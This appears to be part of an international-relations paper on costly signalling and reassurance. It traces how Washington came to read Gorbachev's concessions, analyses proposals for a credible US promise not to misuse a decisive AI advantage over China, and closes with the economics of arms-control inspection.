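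This cost differs from that of tied hands because the leader suffers it when the rival stays silent, even if the leader has kept every promise. A rival's hard-liners could therefore help bring down a conciliatory leader by doing nothing, then cite the tougher successor as proof that they were right. The leader could reduce this risk by approaching the rival privately before announcing anything. Voters would not see a refusal, but a private offer would be easier to deny, so the rival would have less reason to believe it.

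## How Washington changed its view of Moscow, 1985–1990

Between 1985 and 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of concessions to the United States. American leaders expected the Soviet Union to expand at the start of this period, but by the end they were discussing how Soviet troops would leave Germany, and there had been no war. Historians can now read many of the American documents, so they can compare what particular officials believed after each concession with what they should have believed according to signalling theory.

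President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but he also wanted to talk to its leaders and wrote to them personally. *Bringing Down the Walls* (Savranskaya, 2014) describes two versions of an early letter to Leonid Brezhnev. Reagan's handwritten version asked for constructive dialogue, while the State Department's accused Moscow of seeking military superiority. Soviet leaders found such mixed messages confusing and usually replied to the most hostile part.

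Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, took an even harder line than the president. The secretary of state, George Shultz, was less hawkish, and before 1985 he did not think Moscow wanted to dominate the world.

### The concessions and their reception

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. That summer he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused and went on testing. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh 2007) reports Kydd's finding that this moratorium had little effect on American beliefs. Moscow could resume testing whenever it liked, so a hostile government could have made the same offer. In December, a month after the two leaders first met in Geneva, Reagan still said that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals.

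In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. People in the West dismissed the plan as propaganda, though Savranskaya considers it serious. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolition at Reykjavik in October, but the talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme, which Moscow feared would help the United States to attack. Reagan repeatedly offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

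Gorbachev then accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range missiles that required much larger Soviet cuts than American ones. Under the treaty, signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,800 missiles and the United States about 850. Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), finds that Gorbachev's acceptance was a major reason Reagan and Shultz began revising their views in 1987. It did not change Weinberger's view. He wrote in 1990 that Gorbachev had given Reagan exactly the treaty he wanted, but that this did not mean the Soviet Union had dropped its aggressive aims. American intelligence agencies thought the treaty did not reduce the Soviet Union's ability to wage nuclear war.

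The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan further changed Reagan and Shultz's view of Moscow. Gorbachev announced it in February 1988, and troops began to leave that spring. Reagan and Shultz took this to mean the end of the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claim that it could use force to keep communist governments in power in its bloc. They were also impressed by Gorbachev's proposals for a Communist Party conference that summer, which included competitive elections, secret ballots, term limits and independent courts. The American ambassador, Jack Matlock, thought these ideas were revolutionary by Soviet standards. When Reagan visited Moscow in May, he told a reporter that he had been talking about another era when he called the Soviet Union an evil empire.

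The intelligence agencies still disagreed with Reagan and Shultz. In joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates, they described Gorbachev's initiatives throughout 1987 and 1988 as tactical. The CIA predicted neither the withdrawal from Afghanistan nor the cut of 500,000 troops that Gorbachev announced in December 1988. American assessments of the military balance did not change until late 1989, after the cuts had begun. That delay was reasonable, because the Soviet Union might not have carried out the cuts. But Yarhi-Milo finds that the agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did.

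George Bush became president in January 1989 and ordered a policy review instead of continuing where Reagan had left off. Two days after the inauguration, his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said on television that the Cold War was not over. In April the new defence secretary, Dick Cheney, predicted that Gorbachev would fail and that someone more hostile would probably replace him. Then the Soviet Union allowed non-communist governments to take power in Eastern Europe. Walsh reports that this greatly strengthened American officials' belief that Moscow wanted to cooperate.

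### Deeds and personal impressions

The order of these changes broadly supports Kydd's theory of reassurance. Offers that Moscow could easily take back did little to change American views, which shifted much more after concessions that a predatory state would have hated to make. Kydd measured American beliefs using a broad sample of opinion, including politicians, commentators and newspaper editorials. That method is good at finding the main trend but can hide people who saw the same evidence and did not change their minds.

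Yarhi-Milo attributes those differences to selective attention, drawing on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three historical cases. She argues that leaders notice evidence that is vivid or fits what they already believe, while intelligence agencies rely on what they are organised to measure. American agencies collected large amounts of data on Soviet weapons and inferred Soviet aims mainly from that data. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s, which made the Soviet Union look more hostile.

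Reagan paid much more attention to Gorbachev himself. They met at four summits, and Reagan came to call him a friend. Reagan privately gave Gorbachev lists of Soviet citizens who wanted to emigrate, and was impressed when some of them received permission. The permits required little of the Soviet state, but Reagan counted them as real deeds because they answered a personal request. Shultz similarly trusted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. When Shevardnadze told him in September 1987 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan, Shultz believed him, months before any troops left.

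Reagan's liking for Gorbachev does not fully explain his change of view. In December 1985, after the two had met, Reagan still said that Soviet goals were unchanged. Weinberger, his defence secretary, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and never changed his mind, even after the later concessions. This suggests that Reagan needed both the concessions and the meetings, although two people are thin evidence. Weinberger also thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism was the best guide to his intentions, and still cited it in 2002.

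Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and concluded that he would keep his word. Hitler broke it six months later. Chamberlain had relied on much the same kind of evidence as Reagan. Yarhi-Milo asks how leaders form beliefs, not whether those beliefs are correct.

Meetings changed Soviet beliefs too. According to Savranskaya, Gorbachev no longer thought after Geneva that Reagan might start a nuclear war. In January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Gorbachev may therefore have seen less danger in his concessions than Americans assumed, though the concessions could still reveal his intentions.

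### What the sender risked

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that American policymakers believed a Soviet signal when the leader had risked his own position by acting against the interests of powerful groups at home, such as the army. On this account, they looked for this personal risk rather than for losses to the country, which a concession can cause without endangering the leader. A leader who takes such a risk cannot easily make ordinary citizens bear all the consequences if the attempt fails.

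Bowen tested this idea on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, including arms talks, troop cuts and wider political agreements. He classed five American assessments as correct and four as incorrect, and found support for his theory. The 1988 troop cut is the only one of the nine from Gorbachev's time, so the study cannot explain the whole change of view between 1985 and 1990.

In 1956 the Soviet Union announced a cut of 1.2 million troops, more than twice the cut Gorbachev announced in 1988. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Bowen classes the American assessment in 1956 as incorrect and the one in 1988 as correct, so the size of a cut does not seem to determine how accurately a rival judges it. By 1988, though, Washington had also seen the missile treaty and the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan.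 Those earlier steps might explain the difference just as well as the political risk Gorbachev took.

### What a new leader changes

When a state gets a new leader, its rival can revise its view of that state without admitting that the earlier view was wrong. Reagan did this in 1987. He stood by calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, because earlier Soviet leaders had followed a programme of expansion. This left him free to judge Gorbachev separately.

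Reagan had been looking for a Soviet leader he could negotiate with for some time. Three Soviet leaders died between 1982 and 1985, and he complained to his wife that they kept dying on him. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, met Gorbachev in December 1984, before he took power, and then flew to Washington and told Reagan that Gorbachev was someone they could do business with.

A change of leader can greatly alter a rival's beliefs even before the new leader does anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the old Soviet leader is peaceful. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that his successor shares his aims and, if not, a 50 percent chance that the successor is peaceful. Its estimate that the successor is peaceful is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, or 22 percent. If the successor then does something that peaceful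 leaders do 90 percent of the time and predatory ones 20 percent of the time, the estimate rises to 56 percent. The same action by the old leader would have raised Washington's estimate for him to only 33 percent.

Observers who think that a state's aims outlast its leaders have less reason to reconsider those aims when a new leader arrives. American intelligence analysts assumed that Soviet objectives remained the same under Gorbachev. Cheney worried instead that Gorbachev could be sincere and still lose power to someone who was not. The change of president in Washington slowed American policy for several months. Although Bush had been Reagan's vice-president, he and his advisers wanted to judge Gorbachev for themselves.

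### Tricks, weakness and different standards of proof

People who distrust a rival can explain a concession as a trick or as a sign of weakness. American intelligence analysts used both explanations. They thought Gorbachev wanted better relations so that NATO would build fewer weapons while the Soviet economy recovered, after which Moscow could pursue its old goals from a stronger position.

The view that Soviet concessions were only a pause before the next attack had some basis, since economic trouble did push Gorbachev towards retreat. But it was very hard to disprove, because its supporters could treat a larger concession as a cleverer trick. Giving up Eastern Europe was harder to explain this way, because Moscow lost much of what such a trick would have protected.

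People may also demand stronger evidence of friendly intentions than of hostile ones. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample of Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as a credible sign of hostility, but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. If officials react similarly, a state that loses its rival's trust through one small deployment might not regain it with a much larger withdrawal.

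The same concession can even push hawks and doves further apart. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals polarised opinion where the usual models would predict agreement.

Suppose a dove thinks a rival is 60 percent likely to be peaceful and a hawk thinks it is 20 percent likely. Both expect a peaceful rival to make a concession 90 percent of the time. The dove thinks a predatory rival would make it only 20 percent of the time, but the hawk suspects a trick and puts the figure at 80 percent. After the concession, both use Bayes' rule to update their estimates that the rival is peaceful. The dove's rises from 60 to 87 percent and the hawk's from 20 to 22 percent. The gap between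 them grows from 40 to 65 percentage points, although neither has miscalculated.

If the hawk accepted the dove's view of how predatory states behave, the first concession would raise the hawk's confidence that Moscow is not predatory to 53 percent. A second like it would raise it to 84 percent, with the dove then at 97 percent. Walsh expects this convergence when a state keeps sending costly signals, but it depends on the hawk agreeing that a predatory rival would not have acted this way.

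Weinberger never agreed. Yarhi-Milo argues that people like him differ from the observer in the standard model, whose view must change at least a little when surprising evidence arrives. This is hard to prove from historical documents, because they rarely show what an official thought a hostile Soviet leader would have done instead. Without that information, a memorandum by a hawk who suspected a trick may look the same as one by a hawk who ignored the evidence.

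Leaders and analysts did not correct each other either. Shultz clashed repeatedly with Robert Gates, a senior CIA official, and later said he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union. Yarhi-Milo told Princeton Alumni Weekly that leaders treat an adversary's intentions more emotionally, which makes them less open to what analysts tell them. In this case the leaders changed their minds sooner, but ignoring the analysts would have been dangerous if Gorbachev had been lying.

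### Did Washington come to trust Moscow?

Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that states cannot read each other's intentions with confidence, because neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. His chapter *The End of the Cold War* applies this argument to 1985–1990 and concludes that each side remained acutely uncertain about the other, even after the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts. During the last two years of the Cold War, only the United States kept competing for security, because the Soviet Union could no longer afford to.

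Other scholars disagree. Forsberg describes the end of the Cold War as the growth of trust, and Kydd was one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

Part of this dispute is about how much confidence counts as trust. If an American official's estimate of the chance that Moscow was peaceful rose from 20 to 60 percent, Kydd would be right to say that the concessions had worked, and Rosato would be right to say that the official was still deeply uncertain. The official might still refuse to show restraint if the harm from Moscow exploiting it would be great enough.

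American policy towards Germany in 1990 looks like what a government in roughly that position would do. The Bush administration insisted that a united Germany belong to NATO and that American troops stay there, which would protect Western Europe if Soviet policy changed again. To calm Soviet fears, it also proposed limits on the German army, let Soviet troops stay for a transition period and persuaded NATO to describe nuclear weapons as a last resort. Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviets that a neutral Germany might build its own nuclear weapons. These assurances are weak evidence of trust, because Washington needed Soviet consent and had good reason to offer them even if it distrusted Moscow.

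Rosato's claim fits Bush's cautious advisers better than it fits Reagan, who left office with a much warmer view of Soviet intentions. It also explains Soviet restraint better than it explains American beliefs, because American officials still had to judge whether Moscow would compete again once its economy recovered.

### From a new belief to a new policy

A leader who has changed his mind about a rival may still be unable or unwilling to change policy. Walsh shows this by comparing two American responses to the same Soviet concessions. Bush and the Democrats who controlled Congress wanted much the same outcome on Germany and NATO, and the administration got its way quickly. But they disagreed about spending on economic aid to Eastern Europe.

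Scowcroft told Bush that the United States must not miss the opportunity. Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady replied that Poland would waste the money, as it had in the 1970s, unless it reformed its economy first. Bush wanted to do more but worried about the budget deficit. The administration's plan for Poland included a $100 million fund for private business and $15 million to clean up pollution in Kraków. Hungary would get $30 million for similar purposes. Bush and Scowcroft later called the Polish programme "embarrassingly meager". Congress was willing to spend more.

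Costly signals can bring officials' beliefs about a rival closer together, but officials can still disagree about who should pay for a new policy. The rival may see only the policy that results. A reformer in Warsaw or Moscow who saw a small aid offer could not easily tell whether Washington doubted the reforms or was constrained by its budget deficit.

Domestic opponents also made reassurance harder on the Soviet side. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought that Reagan's early hard line had strengthened the hard-liners in Moscow, whom Gorbachev then had to overcome. That counts against the view that American pressure simply forced the Soviet Union to make peace, though Dobrynin was defending a diplomatic approach he had spent his career on.

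### Causes that came together

The strongest evidence concerns why Americans disagreed with one another. Reagan, Weinberger and the intelligence agencies all saw the same Soviet concessions, so differences in Soviet behaviour cannot explain why only some of them changed their minds. Their earlier beliefs, personal contacts and working methods are more likely explanations.

It is hard to say which Soviet change mattered most, because a new leader, an economic crisis and a series of concessions arrived within a few years of one another. Neither economic decline nor a new leader was enough alone. Soviet growth had fallen sharply by the late 1970s without convincing Americans that Moscow was peaceful, and Gorbachev had been in power for about two years before Reagan began to revise his view. Nobody can tell from this case whether the same concessions would have persuaded Reagan if Brezhnev had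 made them.

The 1985–1990 case does not show how Washington would have read concessions from a thriving Soviet Union. Such a state might never have offered them, but if it had, they might have been more convincing, because American analysts could not have explained them as a pause for economic recovery.

The United States and China do not have the same combination of causes in AI that changed Washington's view of Moscow. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so no recent change of leader has prompted American officials to reconsider. American presidents change more often, which gives Beijing more occasions to revise its view but also more reason to doubt that a new policy will last. Gorbachev could reassure Americans by giving up missiles and territory the Soviet Union already had, but much of what Washington and Beijing fear from each other's AI does not exist yet, so neither can reassure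 the other by giving it up.

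## Promises about AI power a state does not yet have

If an American president promised not to misuse a decisive lead in AI, officials in Beijing would have to guess how the United States would behave with a kind of power that no government has had. They might learn little from how it has behaved as one great power among several.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could make such a promise believable. They define restraint as choosing not to threaten a rival's survival even after AI has made that easy. A restrained United States could still try to win the AI race. They argue that restraint would make the country safer, because a rival that fears for its survival may start a preventive war while it still can. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to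 win a nuclear war.

### Why good behaviour today proves little

A decisive advantage could be worth far more than anything a state can give up or risk today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose Washington staked 5 percent of a year's national income on keeping its word. If AI then made the economy ten times larger, the same stake would equal only half a percent of a year's income. Other constraints could weaken too, because a state that no longer needs allies or trading partners has less to fear from offending them.

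The kind of restraint Kydd describes is also less persuasive before a state has the AI advantage. Until then, a predatory state has little to cheat with, so it can behave well for years while giving up almost nothing.

The type shift problem is that a state's intentions may change between making a promise and gaining the power it concerns. An election may bring in a more aggressive government, or the same leader may want more as more comes within reach. Patell and Guest mention the old saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Standard signalling models leave this problem out because they assume a state's type never changes.

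A large enough penalty for breaking the promise might overcome the power shift problem. To deal with type shift as well, the penalty would have to bind a government that never agreed to it.

### A game about buying trust

The paper's appendix models the problem as a game. State A will gain a decisive advantage unless State B attacks it first. A knows whether it is peaceful or predatory, but B does not. A first offers an assurance that requires some sacrifice, and B then decides whether to attack. If B does not attack, A gains its advantage and decides whether to use it against B.

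Suppose a war would cost each side 10. If A used its advantage, B would lose 40. A predatory A would gain 20 by using it, and a peaceful A would gain nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

A sunk cost, which A pays at once whatever it does later, cannot reassure B. A peaceful A would pay up to 10, the amount it saves by avoiding a war. A predatory A saves the same 10 and expects to gain another 20 from being trusted, so it would pay up to 30. B learns nothing from the payment, because a predatory A would pay any amount that a peaceful A would. Installment costs, which A pays later but still whatever it does, fail for the same reason.

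This result depends on how much each type of state values its aim. A sunk cost could separate the two types if a peaceful state valued peace more than a predatory state valued domination, as in the earlier example where trust was worth 6 to the peaceful state and 4 to the predatory one. Patell and Guest think that when a decisive advantage is at stake, the predatory state values domination more than the peaceful state values peace, which is plausible if the advantage is as large as people fear.

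Tied hands work differently, because A pays only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is 15, a predatory A still comes out 5 ahead by using its advantage, and B should not trust it. If the penalty is 25, using the advantage would leave A 5 worse off, so A leaves it unused. The general condition is

m ≥ V

where m is the penalty for breaking the promise and V is what a predatory state would gain by domination. Reducible costs have the same condition. A might deposit 25 with a third party and get it back only if it kept its word.

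When the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, both types make the promise and keep it. B still can't tell whether A is peaceful, but it no longer needs to know, because the penalty leads A to keep the promise either way.

In the game, a promise could reveal A's type only if a predatory state feared being overtaken so much that it preferred an immediate war to holding an advantage it could not use. With these numbers, the penalty would then have to be at least 30. A nuclear power seems unlikely to prefer being attacked.

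In a final version, B is sure that A is peaceful today but thinks A may turn predatory later. B's expected loss from waiting is 40 times the probability of that change. B would lose 10 in a war, so it attacks if it puts the probability above 25 percent. If B would lose 200 from domination instead of 40, the threshold falls to 5 percent.

In the game, this kind of change undoes a tied-hands promise only if the new government expects to gain more than the penalty. A penalty of 25 would deter a newly predatory government that expected to gain 20, just as it would have deterred an old one. It would not deter a government that valued domination at 30. That could easily happen, but the promise would then fail because the penalty was too small for the new government. The appendix's claim that this kind of change can undo a promise that would otherwise work therefore doesn't quite follow from the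 game.

### Who could punish a dominant state?

A state that ties its hands with a promise ordinarily relies on an audience to punish it for breaking that promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment on East Asia which concluded that a state's international reputation can make its assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a state by treating it worse in later dealings, which matters much less to a state that can dominate them.

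Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies would keep using the chips remotely to train models and serve customers, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The risk of losing the chips would give the United States a material reason to keep its word, whatever voters or allies thought.

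This solves the problem of when to return a deposit, because the chips could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful. If Washington deposited money and got it back on a fixed date, it could wait for that date and attack the next day. A deposit with an end date might still give the rival time to catch up or the two governments time to negotiate.

Making the deposit large enough is harder. Congress would probably refuse to send enough chips abroad to outweigh the gains from domination, and the United States could keep building data centres at home. A dominant United States might also take the chips back by force. To do so, it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The host would also need the courage to punish a country that had just demonstrated its power over its enemies.

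Patell and Guest also consider making the punishment automatic. A device might cut the power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent serious retaliation. They compare this to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. A device would not depend on such political agreement, but it could be fooled, and a false alarm would be more dangerous if the automatic punishment were heavier. A rival could fake evidence of an American strike to switch off American data centres just before launching its own attack.

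### Rules for models and presidents

Some of the proposed measures need no new technology. AI developers already write model specifications, or constitutions, that set out how they intend a model to behave, and they train the model to comply. The US government could have them add a principle of respecting other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter. It could also limit its own use of models without the principle, audit any such use and hold a public process before changing the text.

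A clause like this would be a modest signal, because removing it would take some effort and attract attention. It would be far from a guarantee, because training sometimes fails to produce the behaviour a developer wants, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. China would therefore need to know how developers had trained the model and that nobody had altered it since.

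A model that always refused to help with conquest might still help invent something that people could use for conquest without the model's help. It might also help build a successor that had no clause against helping with conquest. Patell and Guest discuss requiring each model to pass the clause on to the next, but making an AI system's goals permanent would be dangerous if developers had got those goals wrong.

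Congress could make it harder for a president to use a decisive advantage alone. Under current American law, a president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days. Administrations have argued that some operations fall outside these rules, including the 2011 air strikes on Libya. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, and they note that the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-enabled first strike that involved no soldiers and ended within hours.

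Covert action is an even easier way around Congress. The president normally has to tell the intelligence committees about a covert operation before it starts, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only a few senior members of Congress. If the president gives no advance notice, the law requires a report "in a timely fashion", and the White House and Congress have disagreed about what that means. A fixed deadline for the report would close part of this loophole.

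The main weakness of relying on Congress is that it might approve the use of force. Congress can stop a reckless president, but that is less reassuring to a rival that fears the United States as a whole. The war powers reform bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023 that Patell and Guest review all failed to become law. Still, a statute is harder to reverse than a speech, so it protects better against a change of president.

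Reassurance of this kind can also cause alarm. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons in "special access programs", and it can limit reporting on some of these programs to a handful of people in Congress. Ending that limit for weapons developed with AI would increase oversight, but it might also convince Beijing that the United States was about to have such weapons.

### Weapons that can only defend

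A promise would need no penalty if the United States could make itself unable to break it. Patell and Guest call an action that does this a "foreclosure guarantee". One example is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after its sensors detect an enemy attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in 1987.

Militaries already put locks on nuclear weapons so that nobody can fire them without authorisation. Those locks restrain individual officers, but an active shield would have to restrain the whole government that owned it. The owner might unlock it by feeding it false data indicating an attack, and the enemy might find a way to keep it locked during a real one. Each side would also have a reason to propose firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

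A simpler rule, such as having a missile disable itself when it enters a particular country's airspace, would be easier to enforce because the missile would only need to detect its location. But the United States could not use that missile to retaliate against the country either, so it would give up deterrence along with the ability to attack.

Active shields would reassure China only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and China could check that the United States was not also building ordinary weapons. Patell and Guest accept that deposits, active shields and automatic punishments are far outside normal policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today, and they do not claim that it should.

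### When a rival has doubts

None of these measures would satisfy a rival that was certain the United States both would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. Patell and Guest largely concede this, but they reply that real governments are much less certain, so several weak measures together may be enough to prevent an attack.

In the game, B attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 25 percent. Suppose B is China, and it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would use that advantage to dominate it. Measures that lowered this chance to 40 percent would not prevent an attack, because 40 percent is still above the threshold. Now suppose China sees only a 60 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would gain it if so. The chance of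 domination would then be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 29 percent, and the same measures would lower it to about 19 percent, so China would not attack.

Penalties can also add up. Suppose a president would lose 6 from a damaged reputation, 5 from lost chips and 4 from a fight with Congress. The total of 15 would stop a president who expected to gain 12 from domination, but not one who expected to gain 20. But the measures may not be independent, since a president with enough support to defy Congress could probably rewrite the model specifications too.

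A rival has good reasons to doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even perfect missile defence would not make a country safe from nuclear retaliation, because an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities. A rival may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise would have to hold only until the rival caught up.

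These doubts could disappear just when the promise matters most. If American AI advanced quickly, China might raise its first two estimates to 90 percent each. The measures that had lowered the chance of domination to 19 percent would then lower it only to about 32 percent, and China would attack. Layered measures therefore look more useful for keeping the next few years calm than for preventing an attack once one side is clearly about to win.

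### Other proposals from 2026

Researchers at RAND have proposed strategies that require less trust. In the February essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. This promise concerns how a state will treat its rival's AI, whereas Patell and Guest are concerned with how a state will use its own. Mazarr admits that trust between the two countries is too low for pledges alone to solve the problem. The plan relies mainly on resilience measures, such as dispersing and protecting data centres, defending infrastructure and keeping the ability to retaliate after an attack.

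Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. If that is right, the power shift problem becomes less severe. Each new capability would give the leading state a limited chance to exploit its rival, and the rival could see whether it did. Mazarr also recommends restraint in using new AI capabilities as they appear. If progress comes in one sudden jump, the rival will not have these earlier chances to judge how the leading state uses its advantage.

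Game models by another RAND researcher suggest that a bare pledge not to attack would be fragile. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-off game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives both countries the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first makes the incentives worse. In such a game, a promise not to sabotage has no force unless something else penalizes breaking it.

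Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, rely on promises even less. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help the United States whatever the rival intended. But they do little to calm the rival and could worry it, since a country that cannot disrupt American AI has lost one way of stopping the United States from dominating it.

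Karl Mueller discusses this conflict in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state can reassure its rival by leaving itself open to punishment, but only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to matter. The United States could, in principle, deliberately leave its data centres exposed, but Mueller notes that the American AI industry is so large, and has so much spare capacity, that making it vulnerable enough would be difficult. Private companies also own most of it, and they would have to agree.

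*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses "restraint" in an older American foreign policy sense, to mean a strategy of fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. It holds that Chinese progress in AI is not an existential threat to the United States, and it favours less punitive trade policies. Such a strategy might make the United States look less dangerous to China. But it contains nothing to bind a later government, which would be in a good position to reverse it if the country had invested heavily in AI at home.

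### What Washington and Beijing have said

China may not yet feel the fear that these proposals address. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not foresee a moment of profound disadvantage. They expect gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. This summary is second-hand and dates from early 2026, and views could change quickly after a visible American breakthrough.

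Official American statements suggest different intentions. Quaranto reports that in January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". The 2026 National Defense Strategy says that a decent peace is possible on terms that favour Americans but that China could also accept. NIPP (2026), published by the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, dismisses that claim as "quite without substance". Mueller warns that foreign audiences tend to notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. A suspicious official in Beijing would therefore probably give more weight to Hegseth's announcement.

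China has made promises about future power for decades. In 1974 Deng Xiaoping told the United Nations that China would never seek to be a superpower, and that if it ever became one and bullied other countries, the world should help the Chinese people to overthrow it. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China said it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs or endanger their sovereignty. Neither statement set a penalty that a powerful China would have to accept if it broke its promise.

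China gave its best-known assurance in 1964, when it tested its first nuclear weapon and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It had almost no arsenal then, and striking a superpower first would have been suicidal, so it gave up little by promising this. China has repeated the pledge ever since, but its arsenal is now much larger, and some American officials doubt that it would keep its word in a war over Taiwan. Sixty years of keeping the promise have not removed that doubt, partly because China had no good reason to break it for most of that time.

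## Inspection and openness between rivals

An inspector only has to see what a rival is doing now, while a state judging a promise about future power has to guess what the rival will do later. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. If a state would spot cheating at once and respond to it, its rival has no reason to cheat, even if the rival is predatory.

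### What inspectors can and cannot see

A clean inspection should reassure a state more when the inspectors would have been likely to find a violation if there were one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 40 percent chance that Beijing has a secret weapons project. Inspectors with wide access would find such a project 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, Washington's estimate should fall to about 17 percent under Bayes' rule. But if they can visit only the sites Beijing has declared, they might find a secret project just 10 percent of the time, and a clean report should lower the estimate only to 37.5 percent.

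Iraq showed how serious undeclared sites can be. Before the Gulf War of 1991 it hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States, and for years afterwards it hid most of its biological weapons programme. Outsiders learned of the hidden work only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002 American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to be good at hiding things, so a lack of evidence no longer reassured them.

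Inspectors learn even less about intentions, because a predatory state that fears detection also complies, and may stop when the inspections end. Arms agreements do expire, as New START's limits on American and Russian nuclear warheads did in February 2026.

Inspection therefore mainly improves a state's estimate of what its rival can do and how soon. That may be enough to prevent a race, since a state that expects early warning can safely wait.

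### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals rarely agree to inspection, which is odd if it works this well. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals refuse it because the access that exposes cheating also exposes secrets that would help an attacker.

A much simplified version of their model shows how this can rule out a deal. Let d be the chance that inspectors detect cheating. Suppose a state would gain 30 by arming undetected and lose 20 if caught. It will comply if 20d is at least 30(1 − d), so d must be at least 0.6. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

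Now suppose the deal is worth 65 to the inspecting state, while attacking is worth 40 + 50d, because closer inspection reveals more weaknesses. The inspecting state will keep the deal only if d is at most 0.5. This is the security requirement, and no level of inspection meets both. If inspections leaked less, so that attacking was worth 40 + 30d, the upper limit would rise to 0.83, and any level between 0.6 and 0.83 would work. (All these numbers are invented.)

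In the full model, if inspection leaked nothing of military value, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see its rival start to arm and could respond just as well as it could have without a deal. In the meantime, both would save the cost of an arms race.

Refusing inspection is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that a state in their model stays closed to protect its position in a conflict. It doesn't need to hide its arming, because everyone already expects it to arm. Saddam similarly feared that inspectors would help to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams, and the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

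Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, where spies and newspapers could follow the work, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have checked whether it had. Britain refused to let inspectors in, partly because they would have seen how few supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Exposure could have helped an enemy, and it could also have damaged an alliance, because France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

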